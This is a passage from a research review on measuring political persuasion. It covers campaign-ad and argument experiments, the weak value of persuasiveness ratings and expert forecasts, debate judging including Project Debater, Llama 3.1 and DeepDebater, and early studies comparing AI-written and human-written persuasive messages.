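| 2020, presidential race | 292 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.50 |

The article's text gives the 2018 standard deviation as 1.5 points, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4. The spread is clearly above zero in 2018 and in the presidential race, but uncertain in the other 2020 races. The spread hardly changes when the researchers compare only advertisements from the same experiment, so differences between samples of respondents do not explain it.

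These differences are small in absolute terms. A true standard deviation of 1.4 pp is about 0.03 standard deviations of an evenly split vote. The differences are larger relative to the average effect. Across the archive, the standard deviation was about half the mean, so an advertisement one standard deviation above average was about 50% more effective than an average one. Both the mean and the spread were smallest in the presidential race, probably because almost everyone already had a firm opinion of Donald Trump.

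Hewitt and his colleagues then tested whether the advertisements' features predicted which ones worked better. Research assistants coded each video for features that scholars and consultants consider important, including tone, messenger, the emotions it tried to arouse, use of facts and testimonials, and production quality. Hardly any feature predicted success consistently. In 39 comparisons of a feature across elections, only one had statistically significant coefficients with the same sign throughout. "Pushier" advertisements in 2020 raised a candidate's ratings more, but did not consistently win more votes. Even that finding is uncertain, because the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy.

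After the correction, the main set of features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice. Explaining 39% would be useful to a campaign if the same features worked in the next election, but features that predicted success in 2018 did not predict it in comparable races in 2020. Voters interpret an advertisement in light of what else they have heard, which changes between elections. The features were also not randomly assigned, so testimonials could have looked ineffective if a campaign used them only for weak candidates.

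### The gain from testing before choosing

A campaign that cannot predict which advertisement will work best can produce several, test them on samples of voters and broadcast the winner. The expected gain depends on how much the advertisements really differ and on how reliably the test detects it. If true effects and errors follow bell curves, the expected effect of the winner is

μ + e × τ × √R

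where μ is the average effect, τ is the true standard deviation between advertisements, R is the reliability of the test and e is the expected lead of the best of n draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. For five advertisements, e is 1.16.

Suppose a presidential campaign tests five advertisements on 700 people each, close to the average in the archive, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for party and other characteristics. With τ at 0.34, reliability is about 0.17. The advertisement that tests best has an expected effect of 0.85 + 1.16 × 0.34 × 0.41, or 1.01 pp, 19% more than one picked at random. With 10,000 people per advertisement, reliability rises to 0.74 and the expected gain over a random pick rises to 40%.

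Neither test could reliably show that the winning advertisement is better than the runner-up. But the campaign only needs to choose better on average than it would at random, and even an unreliable test lets it do that.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign deciding how much to spend on making and testing advertisements. They assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make, that each test subject costs $2.50, and that untested advertising wins one vote for every $200. Simulated campaigns did best when they spent 10–13% of their media budget on producing and testing alternatives. This gained a campaign with $5 million about 15,200 votes on top of the 25,000 that untested advertising would have won, and a campaign with $1 million about 1,600 on top of 5,000. Experiments therefore help rich campaigns most, since they can afford to run more tests and show the best advertisement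 to more people.

The simulation assumes that the effects of all advertisements shrink by the same proportion between the survey and the broadcast. If they don't, the advertisement that does best in the survey may not win the most votes, and the gain would be smaller. Several members of the team have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells this kind of test, but the company agreed in advance to let the academics publish whatever they found, and another researcher independently verified the analysis.

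### Types of argument on twelve British issues

Real advertisements differ in dozens of ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute their success to any one feature. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) controlled these differences more closely in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* by writing their messages to a plan. They chose 14 types of argument common in the British parliament, including appeals to expertise, fairness, history and national greatness, comparisons with other countries, metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives. They also chose 12 policy issues, such as a sugar tax, fracking and a third runway at Heathrow. For every combination of type and issue, they prepared one argument in favour and one against, adapting parliamentary speeches where they could, for a total of 336 arguments.

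In June 2019, 3,317 people each saw four pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair were about the same issue, and in half of the pairs they took the same side. Respondents said which argument they found more persuasive, or that the two were about equally persuasive. Each argument appeared in 79 pairs on average.

A simple percentage of wins would be unfair to an argument that happened to meet strong opponents. Blumenau and Lauderdale used a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons. It gives every argument a strength, α, and relates the odds that argument A beats argument B to the difference between their strengths:

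log(probability that A wins / probability that B wins) = αA − αB

As in item response theory, only the gap between the two arguments' strengths matters, so an argument that is stronger by 0.5 wins 62% of the time. The estimated strengths are those that best fit all the results together, so beating a strong argument counts for more than beating a weak one. Because 28% of answers were "about the same", Blumenau and Lauderdale also estimated how large an advantage an argument needs before respondents will choose it.

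They then added a second layer, which explains the strengths themselves:

α = side of the issue + type of argument + remainder for this particular argument

The side term adjusts for people's preference for arguments that support positions they already hold. It cancels out when both arguments in a pair are on the same side. The type term is the average strength of all arguments of one type, such as the 24 metaphors, after adjusting for side. The remainder is how far one metaphor lies above or below the average metaphor. This is a hierarchical model, which shrinks each argument's estimate towards the average for its type.

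The 14 types differed modestly in strength. Appeals to expertise ranked strongest on average, but the probability that they are truly the strongest was only 53%. Metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives were clearly weaker than the rest. Most of the other types were too close together to rank with confidence.

Arguments of the same type differed much more. Comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments in the experiment when they supported public ownership of the railways, but among the least persuasive when they supported wider surveillance powers. An appeal to national greatness worked fairly well against fracking but not against expanding Heathrow. Some appeals to expertise were among the weakest arguments. Among arguments on the same side of an issue, the standard deviation in strength was 0.47. The typical gap between two of them is therefore about 0.66,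 which means the stronger one wins roughly two times in three, excluding ties.

Part of this variation comes from the fit between the type of argument and the issue. A type that worked well for one side of an issue tended to work well for the other side too, with a correlation of 0.44. Different audiences also tended to favour the same arguments. The strengths of the arguments correlated at 0.94 between people with and without degrees, and at 0.79 between supporters and opponents of Brexit. Conservative and Labour voters agreed least, with a correlation of 0.46.

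### From preferred arguments to changed attitudes

People can call an argument persuasive without changing their minds. In February 2020, eight months after the first experiment and with a general election in between, Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore tested whether the strong arguments changed people's opinions. They recruited 6,600 new respondents and gave each two short paragraphs on an issue, one for the policy and one against. They randomised whether the paragraph in favour contained the strongest arguments and the paragraph against contained the weakest, or the other way round. Respondents then said whether they supported the policy.

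Support was higher on all 12 issues when the paragraph in favour was the strong one, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The difference was largest on the sugar tax, at 19 pp, and averaged about 7 pp in a model that also accounts for paragraph length. Opinion tended to shift more on issues where the first experiment had found a wider gap between strong and weak arguments, a relationship equivalent to a correlation of about 0.8 across the 12 issues. Because the second set of results came from new respondents, the 7-point average isn't inflated in the way top scores usually are.

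The figure measures the effect of changing both sides at once, from weak against strong to strong against weak, rather than the effect of hearing one good argument. Changing one side accounts for about half of it, or 3.5 pp. Even that compares extremes, since each strong paragraph came from the best three of 14 arguments and each weak one from the worst three. If argument strength follows a bell curve, those two groups are about 2.5 standard deviations apart on average. A paragraph whose arguments are one standard deviation stronger would thus gain roughly 1.4 pp, about the same as the spread between advertisements in 2018, so the two kinds of experiment agree better than their headline figures suggest.

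### Why one text per technique misleads

Most experiments on rhetoric compare a text that uses a technique with a text that doesn't, on a single issue. A researcher who wants to know whether metaphors work might write one metaphor about crime and show it to 2,000 people. The result is a good estimate of the effect of that text, but the researcher would need to test a sample of metaphors to learn about metaphors in general.

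A larger audience does not help. The difference between one text of type A and one of type B is

(average of A − average of B) + (remainder of text A − remainder of text B) + sampling noise

and more respondents reduce only the noise. Suppose type A is better than type B by 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.4 around the average for their type. The difference between the two remainders then has a standard deviation of 0.57. Even with an unlimited number of respondents, the text of the worse type would win 36% of the time. With 24 texts of each type, the worse type would come out ahead only about 4% of the time.

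Texts that use different techniques can also differ in other ways. If the metaphorical version is shorter than the plain one, for example, the comparison can't separate the effect of metaphor from that of length. A study with one text on each side can't adjust for such differences, but Blumenau and Lauderdale could because they had hundreds of texts. Longer arguments did somewhat better, and the two weakest types had somewhat shorter texts, but adjusting for length and six other features barely changed the ranking of the types.

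It is better to spread the same respondents over many texts. Each text then receives too few answers for a precise estimate, but the researcher can estimate the technique's average effect and how much it varies from text to text.

### Other choices of format and design

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, compared political messages in video and text in two large randomised experiments. They distinguished between whether people believed that an event had really happened and whether it changed their attitudes. They found that video was better than text at convincing people that the event had happened, but that its advantage in changing attitudes and intentions was much smaller.

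This is reassuring for researchers who test persuasion in writing, since a written version of a message seems to keep most of its effect on attitudes. It is weaker evidence about live conversation, in which a speaker can watch the listener's face and respond. It also doesn't show whether the same messages would be the most persuasive in both formats. Blumenau and Lauderdale suspect, for instance, that metaphors might work better in speech.

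Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken looked at message design more broadly by reanalysing the results of many earlier reviews. They examined 30 choices a writer can make, such as whether to tell a story, whether to describe gains or losses, and whether to mention opposing arguments. According to Utrecht University's *Is there a golden formula for designing the most persuasive message?*, they covered 1,149 studies with 280,591 subjects and found that these choices make little difference and that their effects are often unpredictable. For a typical choice, the better option's average advantage was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10.

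The unpredictability matters as much as the small average, because a choice that is better on average, beyond reasonable doubt, can still be worse in many applications. Suppose telling a story has an average advantage of 0.10, and the true advantage varies between applications with a standard deviation of 0.15. Stories would then do worse than plain text about a quarter of the time. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that such uncertainty was common, and that it persisted when they looked separately at conditions in which a technique ought to work best.

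A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to about 0.2 standard deviations, far more than the 0.03 for the 2018 advertisements. The comparison is rough, but the gap may be partly because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and partly because experimenters can write deliberately weak messages that no professional would broadcast. The spread among professional advertisements therefore probably understates how much worse a very bad message would be.

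### What happens outside the survey

All these experiments showed messages to people who had agreed to take a survey. Of the people Coppock and colleagues assigned to watch a campaign advertisement, 91–96% said they had seen one, compared with 2–4% of the control group. At home, many viewers would have looked at their phones or left the room. They would also have seen the advertisement among many others, days or weeks before voting.

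Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with earlier research on television advertising to estimate how much these factors together reduce the effect. An average effect of 1.51 pp in the survey corresponded to about 0.015 pp in the field, a hundredfold reduction. Field experiments also find small effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised where digital advertisements appeared, with more than 1.1 million impressions in total, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

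The hundredfold reduction would not matter for comparing messages if it affected all of them equally. Hewitt and his colleagues knew of no direct test of this, which would require field trials of many different advertisements. They cite reviews by O'Keefe and by Coppock and Green which suggest that results in surveys and laboratories usually agree with results on behaviour. But advertisers also need to make people stop and watch, and an advertisement that does this well has no advantage in a survey where everyone has to watch.

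Respondents may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Presidential advertisements in the Swayable archive moved vote choice by only 0.85 pp on average, so demand effects cannot have added much more than that unless other respondents were reacting against the advertisements. Demand effects should also distort comparisons between messages less than they distort averages. If two advertisements for the same candidate produce equal demand effects, subtracting one estimate from the other cancels them out.

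The exception would be an advertisement that makes the desired answer unusually obvious. This might explain why pushier advertisements in 2020 improved candidates' ratings without consistently winning votes, though nobody has tested this. Blumenau and Lauderdale's second experiment is less prone to the problem because every respondent read arguments on both sides, so somebody eager to please could not easily tell which side the researchers favoured.

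People who already agree with a message create a ceiling, because a respondent who rates a candidate 100 out of 100 cannot go higher. If 40% of an audience is already at the top, a message that moves everyone else by 5 points has an average effect of 3 points, and one that moves them by 10 has an average effect of 6. The gap between the two messages shrinks from 5 points to 3, which makes it harder to detect.

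The evidence that ceilings matter for political advertising is mixed. In 2016, advertisements on the Democratic side shifted Democrats' voting intentions by 2.7 pp (standard error 0.8) and had no clear effect on Republicans, even though Democrats should have had the least room to move towards their own side. In the Swayable archive, however, effects were somewhat larger among independents than among partisans, as expected if partisans were closer to the ends of the scale. Blumenau and Lauderdale reduced the problem of ceilings by choosing issues that divided the public but were not among the most prominent in British politics.

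Respondents who leave before the end can also distort a comparison if one message drives away more of its opponents than another does. Swayable usually kept no record of people who left, but its engineers could reconstruct one for 22 of the 2020 experiments. In those experiments, about 4% of respondents left after seeing a video. The rate of leaving clearly differed between videos in only one of the 22, about as many as chance alone would produce.

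Fading of the effects is harder to rule out as a source of error, because respondents in both advertising studies answered straight after watching. Earlier field research summarised by Coppock, Green and Porter found that the effects of political messages in general elections disappear quickly. Broockman and Kalla's canvassing results show that persuasive effects do not always fade quickly.

Rankings of messages seem to last longer than the messages' effects on people. Hewitt and his colleagues reanalysed studies that had tested the same policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that those that did better in the first test tended to do better in the second. That supports testing in advance, but it doesn't show how long any viewer stays persuaded. A campaign might do better with an advertisement that has a smaller immediate effect if that effect fades more slowly, but researchers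 have very little evidence on whether messages differ in how quickly their effects fade.

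## Ratings, expert forecasts and debate judges as measures of persuasion

A randomised experiment needs hundreds or thousands of people per message to tell good messages from average ones. It is much cheaper to ask a few dozen people which message they find more persuasive, consult a professional, or have judges pick the winner of a debate. The resulting rankings are useful as measures of persuasion only if they resemble a ranking by measured attitude change.

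### Ratings of persuasiveness

Designers of health campaigns often choose between draft messages by asking members of the target audience how convincing they find each one. Daniel O'Keefe tested this practice in a 2018 review of studies that both collected ratings and measured effects. In 151 comparisons of two messages, the higher-rated message was also more effective 58% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. If the comparisons were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 50% to 66%. Ratings may therefore be useless or modestly useful, but they are clearly not a close substitute for measuring attitudes.

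Earlier evidence had looked more encouraging. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 estimates of the correlation between people's ratings and their attitudes. The average was 0.41 after correcting for measurement error, and they concluded that ratings are valuable for developing campaigns. A later review of six studies that followed smokers over time found that their ratings of antismoking messages correlated at 0.26 with their intention to quit and at 0.20 with their attempts to quit.

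O'Keefe at first accepted that such correlations were relevant to choosing a message, but he later argued that this was a mistake, including in his own review. The correlations compare people. They show that someone who rates a message highly tends to have a more favourable attitude afterwards, whereas a campaign needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating has the larger average effect. He illustrated the difference with invented data. Suppose chance decides which of ten people read message A and which read message B:

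| Message | Five readers' ratings | Mean rating | The same readers' attitudes afterwards | Mean attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70 | 85, 75, 65, 55, 45 | 65 |
| B | 85, 75, 65, 55, 45 | 65 | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70 |

Ratings and attitudes correlate at 0.94 across all ten readers, but choosing A for its higher average rating would mean choosing the less effective message. When O'Keefe compared messages instead of people, ranking each study's messages by rating and by effect, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05 over 35 studies.

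The correlation across people may arise because ratings reflect how ready someone already is to change. A smoker who has set a date for quitting is likely to find an antismoking advertisement convincing and to quit, even if the advertisement has no effect. Several studies fit this explanation. People who had recently taken an HIV test, for example, gave higher ratings to messages that encouraged testing. PsyPost describes a related finding from the journal *Cognition*, that people's background beliefs affect how they judge arguments. Dillard and his colleagues argued in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* that a favourable rating is a cause of persuasion and not just a result of it. But two of their data sets, with about 200 people each, contain measurements from only a single time, so it is hard to rule out that an earlier attitude caused both the rating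 and the apparent persuasion.

Even a real correlation between messages' ratings and their effects would leave many wrong choices. If both follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen messages is the more effective one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.41 across messages would mean a correct choice 63% of the time, and O'Keefe's 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. A correlation across messages can also come from a mixture of topics. If messages about recycling were both better liked and more effective than messages about abortion, ratings would correlate with effects over the whole collection without helping anyone choose between two messages about recycling.

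However, the 58% may understate how good ratings are, because the experiments used to identify the more persuasive message are noisy too. If the measured effects had a reliability of 0.2, someone who knew every message's true effect would still pick the message with the larger measured effect only 65% of the time.

Ratings that are right only slightly more often than chance can also be useful. The presidential campaign described earlier, which picks the best of five advertisements, gains 0.16 percentage points by testing each on 700 people, because the results of such a test correlate at about 0.41 with the true effects. Ratings that correlated at 0.25 would gain it 0.10 points for much less money. If the correlation is zero, as the average over the 35 studies suggests, ratings gain it nothing. The evidence doesn't settle whether the true correlation is closer to 0.25 or to zero.

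In reply to O'Keefe, Davis and Duke (2018) argued in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns* that the success of such campaigns supports using ratings to plan them. This is weak evidence, because a campaign that broadcasts only its highest-rated messages doesn't show how the others would have done. Defenders can also point to the precision of ratings. One scale for antismoking messages has a reliability above 0.85 for messages of low to moderate perceived effectiveness. That makes it a good measure of people's opinions of a message, but those opinions may be unrelated to the message's effect on them.

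Ratings probably work best when the messages differ a lot and the researcher pools many judgments. Blumenau and Lauderdale's study met both conditions, and its respondents' favourite arguments later shifted other people's opinions more than their least favourite ones did. A campaign choosing between two competent drafts is usually comparing similar messages and has few judgments to pool.

Measured attitude change is a much better stand-in for behaviour than ratings are for attitude change. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares results within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A researcher who cannot observe behaviour can therefore compare messages on attitudes and lose fairly little information about which is more effective,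 but comparing them on ratings may provide almost none.

This affects how to read research on AI systems, much of which relies on ratings. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of that research, one group of researchers had people compare texts and found GPT-3's political arguments as persuasive as human ones. Another found that people rated GPT-3's messages about COVID-19 vaccines above those of the US Centers for Disease Control, and that the messages produced more favourable views of vaccination. Only the second study provided evidence about changed views. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools both kinds of outcome when it compares AI systems with people. If readers give high marks to fluent text whether or not it changes their views, pooling would make AI systems look more persuasive than they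 are.

### Asking the same people before and after an argument

Pollsters often save money by omitting a control group. They ask people about a policy, show them an argument and ask again, so each person serves as their own comparison. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, tested how much this changes the results. They randomly assigned some Americans to answer once, after reading one argument or none. Others answered at the start and again after each of two arguments. The first experiment, with 1,969 people, was about statehood for Washington, D.C., and the second, with 2,002, was about letting the government negotiate drug prices.

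| Argument | Effect on support, separate groups (pp) | Effect on support, same people asked again (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. residents pay federal taxes | +5.6 | +9.5 |
| D.C. officials have had corruption scandals | −2.2 | −9.2 |
| Negotiation could limit access to new drugs | −23 | −51 |

When separate groups were compared, the two effects on statehood were small enough to be due to chance. Among people who answered repeatedly, both arguments appeared to have large and roughly equal effects. On drug prices, the choice of format would change a political conclusion, since 72% of people who answered only once still supported negotiation after reading the argument, compared with 42% of those who had already given an opinion. This is the only one of the three differences between formats that is clearly not due to chance (p < 0.01, compared with 0.31 for taxes and 0.07 for corruption).

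Many people seem to have treated the repeated question as an invitation to change their answer, although McDonald and Hanmer had thought people might stick to their first one to appear consistent. Some may also have answered a slightly different question, about what they thought of the argument they had just read.

Repeating a question does less harm when there is a control group. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston reported in 2021 that repeated questions made survey experiments more precise without altering the effects. McDonald and Hanmer repeated their question immediately after each argument, and a longer gap might have reduced the inflation. Their results are a stronger reason for caution about debates in which the audience votes before and after, because these debates have no comparable group that votes twice without hearing the speakers.

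### Forecasts by political professionals

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether people who write political messages for a living judge them better than ordinary readers do. The study used 172 written messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. The messages contained arguments that practitioners had used in places like voter guides and politicians' social media accounts.

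According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), researchers measured how well political messages persuaded people in a randomised experiment with 23,167 participants. The treatment groups read messages on three issues, the control group read none, and together they gave 67,215 answers. The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how effective the messages had been. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated how persuadable people were, but after correcting for this, the researchers found that practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Practitioners with more experience, or with expertise in the issue, did no better than other practitioners.

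Noise in the experiment explains part of the poor performance. Each message received at most about 390 answers on average, even if one ignores the control group. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a message's average has a standard error of about 1 point. If the messages' true effects also had a standard deviation of 1 point, reliability would be about 0.5, and a perfect forecaster would pick the measured winner of a pair only 75% of the time, which is still far above "barely better than chance". Noise would also lower both groups' scores, so it can't easily hide a large advantage for the professionals.

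The finding is less surprising given that practitioners can write messages for twenty years without finding out which ones worked. Like Shryer with his classified advertisements, they see how many people respond or whether their candidate wins, but rarely what would have happened with a different message. Broockman and colleagues tested only the ability to choose between existing messages, so practitioners may still be better than the public at writing them. But if a panel of consultants agreed that an AI system's messages were persuasive, that would be very little evidence that they were.

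### Forecasts by language models

Language models might forecast better than people, because they can draw on far more published research than any consultant has read. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models researchers' registered study plans and compared the forecasts with results released after the models' cut-off dates. Across 3,068 standardised effects from 39 papers, the models did substantially better than forecasts of zero or forecasts based on the average effect in other papers.

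*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports much less favourable results for messages about climate change. It compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with simple statistical models. The language models were nearly as good at predicting individual participants' answers, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on scales of 0 to 100, compared with 23 to 24 for the statistical models. The language models' predictions of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on average, roughly twice the error of the statistical models.

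The statistical models could have achieved this without using the content of the messages. They predicted answers from demographic characteristics, which random assignment makes similar in every group. If they used nothing else, their predicted effects would have been close to zero, and the language models did worse than a forecast of no effect for every message. As with ratings, predicting which people hold favourable views is a different skill from predicting which messages change those views.

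The two results may differ because Vivalt had the models forecast effects directly, while the climate study derived effects from simulated answers by individual people, so small errors about each group can accumulate. The tasks also differ. A model could score well across a range of economic interventions by knowing roughly which kinds of programme have large effects, but still be unable to tell which of two paragraphs about a carbon tax is more persuasive. Neither result shows how often a model can pick the better of two messages on the same issue, which is the task the practitioners failed.

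### What debate judges and audiences measure

Competitive debates seem to offer a more direct test, since somebody wins and both sides have the same topic and time limits. Debaters must also defend the side they are given, so they can't build a record by choosing popular causes. In British Parliamentary debating, judges confer after the last speech, rank the teams and score the individual speeches. *DebateBench* (2025) collects the official results for 256 speeches from 32 debates, each more than an hour long.

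A debate judge decides who debated better under the conventions of the format. In American policy debate, for example, debaters are supposed to respond in rebuttal to every argument in the preceding speech, and some read their evidence very fast to fit more in. This can win a round before a specialist judge, but few untrained listeners could follow it. Fashions in style also change, and in a close debate a skilled judge can give plausible reasons for several different results.

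The alternative is to have the audience vote before and after the debate, as in the Danish television debates that Kock and his colleagues studied, and to name the side that gains more votes the winner. This method is biased toward the less popular side. Suppose 79% of an audience supports a motion, 13% opposes it and 8% is undecided. If one in ten supporters and one in ten opponents switch sides for reasons unrelated to the speeches, 7.9% of the audience moves to the opposition and 1.3% moves to support. The opposition then gains 6.6 points without having persuaded anyone. Strategic voters can also inflate their side's gain by hiding their real view in the first vote.

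### IBM's Project Debater

Those percentages come from a real debate in February 2019 between IBM's AI system Project Debater and Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championship. IBM had spent about seven years on the system, according to Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, and the system could search some 400 million newspaper articles and Wikipedia pages. In its first public debates in 2018, it produced ample evidence at short notice but sometimes rambled or sounded flat, according to the World Economic Forum's *This AI has been debating real humans* (2018).

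In Project Debater's public debates, each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave a four-minute opening, a four-minute rebuttal and a two-minute closing statement, according to Hot Air's *Humans defeat AI in debate for now* (2021). The motion in 2019 was that the government should subsidise preschool. Project Debater used a large amount of research to argue for the subsidy. Its human opponent, Natarajan, relied more on principle, arguing that money spent on preschool can't be spent on something else.

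| Measure | Project Debater (for) | Natarajan (against) |
|---|---|---|
| Support before the debate | 79% | 13% |
| Support after the debate | 62% | 30% |
| Change | −17 points | +17 points |
| Audience members who found this side more informative | 58% | 20% |

Natarajan won on the change in votes, but Project Debater still had twice as much support at the end, and far more of the audience thought it had enriched their knowledge. The side the audience found more informative therefore lost votes, much as readers can rate a message highly without changing their minds. Part of the 17-point swing may be the drift away from the more popular side described above, although 10% of people switching at random would explain only 6.6 points.

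The debate is weak evidence of how persuasive AI was, even in 2019. It covered only one motion, and the producers did not repeat it with the sides reversed. The audience also knew that one speaker was a machine and could hear its synthetic voice. A human champion reading the same words might have kept more votes.

### Llama 3.1 in Oxford-style debates

Written debates with anonymous speakers remove the effect of voice and identity. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five independent raters read each six-turn debate, chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

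The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most qualities of substance, such as evidence, originality and convincingness.

Each debate received five verdicts, for a total of 500, and 51.2% would be 256 of them. If all 500 were independent, the standard error of the win rate would be 2.2 percentage points. But raters of the same debate read the same words, so their verdicts probably agree more often than independent ones would, and the standard error could be as high as 5 points. The result is good evidence that the model was competitive with these debaters, but it can't show whether the model was slightly better or worse than its average opponent.

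Sixth place is even less certain. The model was in all 100 debates, while each human debated five times on average. The humans' scores are therefore much noisier, which spreads them out and moves some ordinary debaters above the model and others below it. With more debates per person, the model's rank could change considerably in either direction.

Belluzzo and colleagues also recorded the raters' own positions before and after each debate. Raters tended to move towards the side they had chosen as the winner, whether a human or the model had argued for it. This gives some support for using verdicts to measure persuasion, but it is again a correlation across raters, and a rater who finds one side convincing will naturally both move towards it and vote for it. Testing whether better debaters persuade more would require comparing debaters to see whether those with higher win rates also cause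 larger average shifts in raters' positions.

### DeepDebater and automated judges

In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) criticised Project Debater's format as short, simplified and unlike any real tournament. Their system, DeepDebater, conducts full policy debates with eight speeches and cross-examination. It divides the work among groups of AI agents. For the side proposing a plan, separate groups argue that a problem exists, that nobody is already solving it and that the plan would solve it. Within each group, some agents search a database of more than three million pieces of evidence from past tournaments, while another criticises the draft and can send it back for revision. Each later speech takes the whole debate so far into account.

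Roush and colleagues ran 20 simulated rounds. In ten, DeepDebater attacked a human-written opening case, and in the other ten it defended its own case against a human-written attack. A version of Google's Gemini read the transcripts and awarded DeepDebater 17 of the 20 rounds. The researchers also showed five experienced debate coaches three arguments by the system and three by humans. The coaches rated the system's arguments higher for quality (4.3 against 3.7 out of 5), factual accuracy and faithfulness to the evidence.

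With 20 rounds, a 95% interval for DeepDebater's win rate runs from about 62% to 97%, so chance is unlikely to explain its majority of wins. A bigger limitation than the sample size is that DeepDebater argued against a written human text, which its author could not adapt after DeepDebater replied. Winning against such a text is easier than winning against a person who can respond.

The automated judge is another reason for caution. When Claude and GPT-4.1 judged the same transcripts, they gave DeepDebater win rates of 80% and 83%, and mostly agreed with Gemini. (One verdict on each of 20 rounds can't produce a win rate of 83%, so the figure for GPT-4.1 must come from a different count.) This agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one company's model, but the models may share the same preferences. The Gemini judge often praised DeepDebater for the quality and density of its evidence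 and for answering the other side point by point. A system that produces a lot of text has an advantage by that standard, but an undecided listener might stop following it.

Earlier automated judges had similar problems. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 identified the winner about 86% of the time, comparable to human evaluators, but that GPT-3.5 did worse than random guessing when the prompt asked for the loser. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), ten human debaters spoke their arguments and software transcribed them. The automated judge gave the debaters lower marks for sources because people rarely cite references when speaking. Newer models are probably less sensitive to prompt wording, but even a good judge can reward something other than persuasion.

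Calling DeepDebater "superpersuasive" is misleading on this evidence, because the experiments measured whether AI judges and debate coaches preferred its arguments, not whether the arguments changed any listener's opinion.

### From winning a debate to persuading a listener

Debaters who beat strong opponents can find good arguments for an assigned position at short notice, organise them clearly and answer objections. These skills probably help at least a little in persuading someone who has not made up their mind.

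But a verdict compares two performances, both of which may leave a listener's opinion unchanged. Debating also differs from persuading someone in private. Debaters answer their opponent's objections in front of people who are trying to judge fairly. An undecided listener in a private conversation may have a different worry, such as what a policy would cost their family, and the persuader first has to find out what it is. A debater who answers every objection well could do worse at this than someone who asks a few questions.

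A direct test would correlate the same people's debating records with their persuasive effects, but this would be hard to do for individuals. Suppose 20 debaters each held 100 conversations, and their true persuasive effects had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found within their groups of human persuaders. If single outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability of the debaters' persuasion scores is only about 0.11. Even if debating skill were identical to persuasive ability and the debating records contained no errors, the expected correlation would be only about 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.2. The test could therefore easily miss a perfect relationship. It is more practical to compare debaters as a group with other groups.

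## Experiments comparing AI systems with ordinary people

In most experiments that compare AI systems with people, the people have been members of the public recruited online. They serve as the human baseline, so their skill, incentives and working conditions affect the result as much as the choice of AI system does. The first experiments compared single written messages and found AI systems about as persuasive as people. In later experiments, the persuader and the persuadee talked to each other, and in some of these the AI system was more persuasive.

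### Single messages

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) describes an early test by the company that develops the Claude models. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words supporting it, and rated the claim again. The 56 claims concerned issues on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Three participants wrote an argument for each claim, and the most persuasive author earned a bonus. The models wrote theirs with four different prompts, and Anthropic averaged the results.

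The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. The human writers had no special training in persuasion. Averaging over four prompts understated how persuasive the models could be, since anyone using a model to persuade would choose the prompt that worked best.

The test had no group that rated the claims twice without reading an argument for them. Instead, Anthropic had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly changed. This shows that participants did not give in to every argument, but people are much surer about the freezing point of water than about ethics in space. Asking the same question twice may also have inflated the effects, as it did for McDonald and Hanmer, but any inflation probably affected the results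 for both Claude and the human writers, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

In the same year, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a proper control group (*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, 2024). They showed 25,982 Americans either one message on a political issue, written by a researcher or one of 24 language models, or no message. Messages from an average-sized model moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones.

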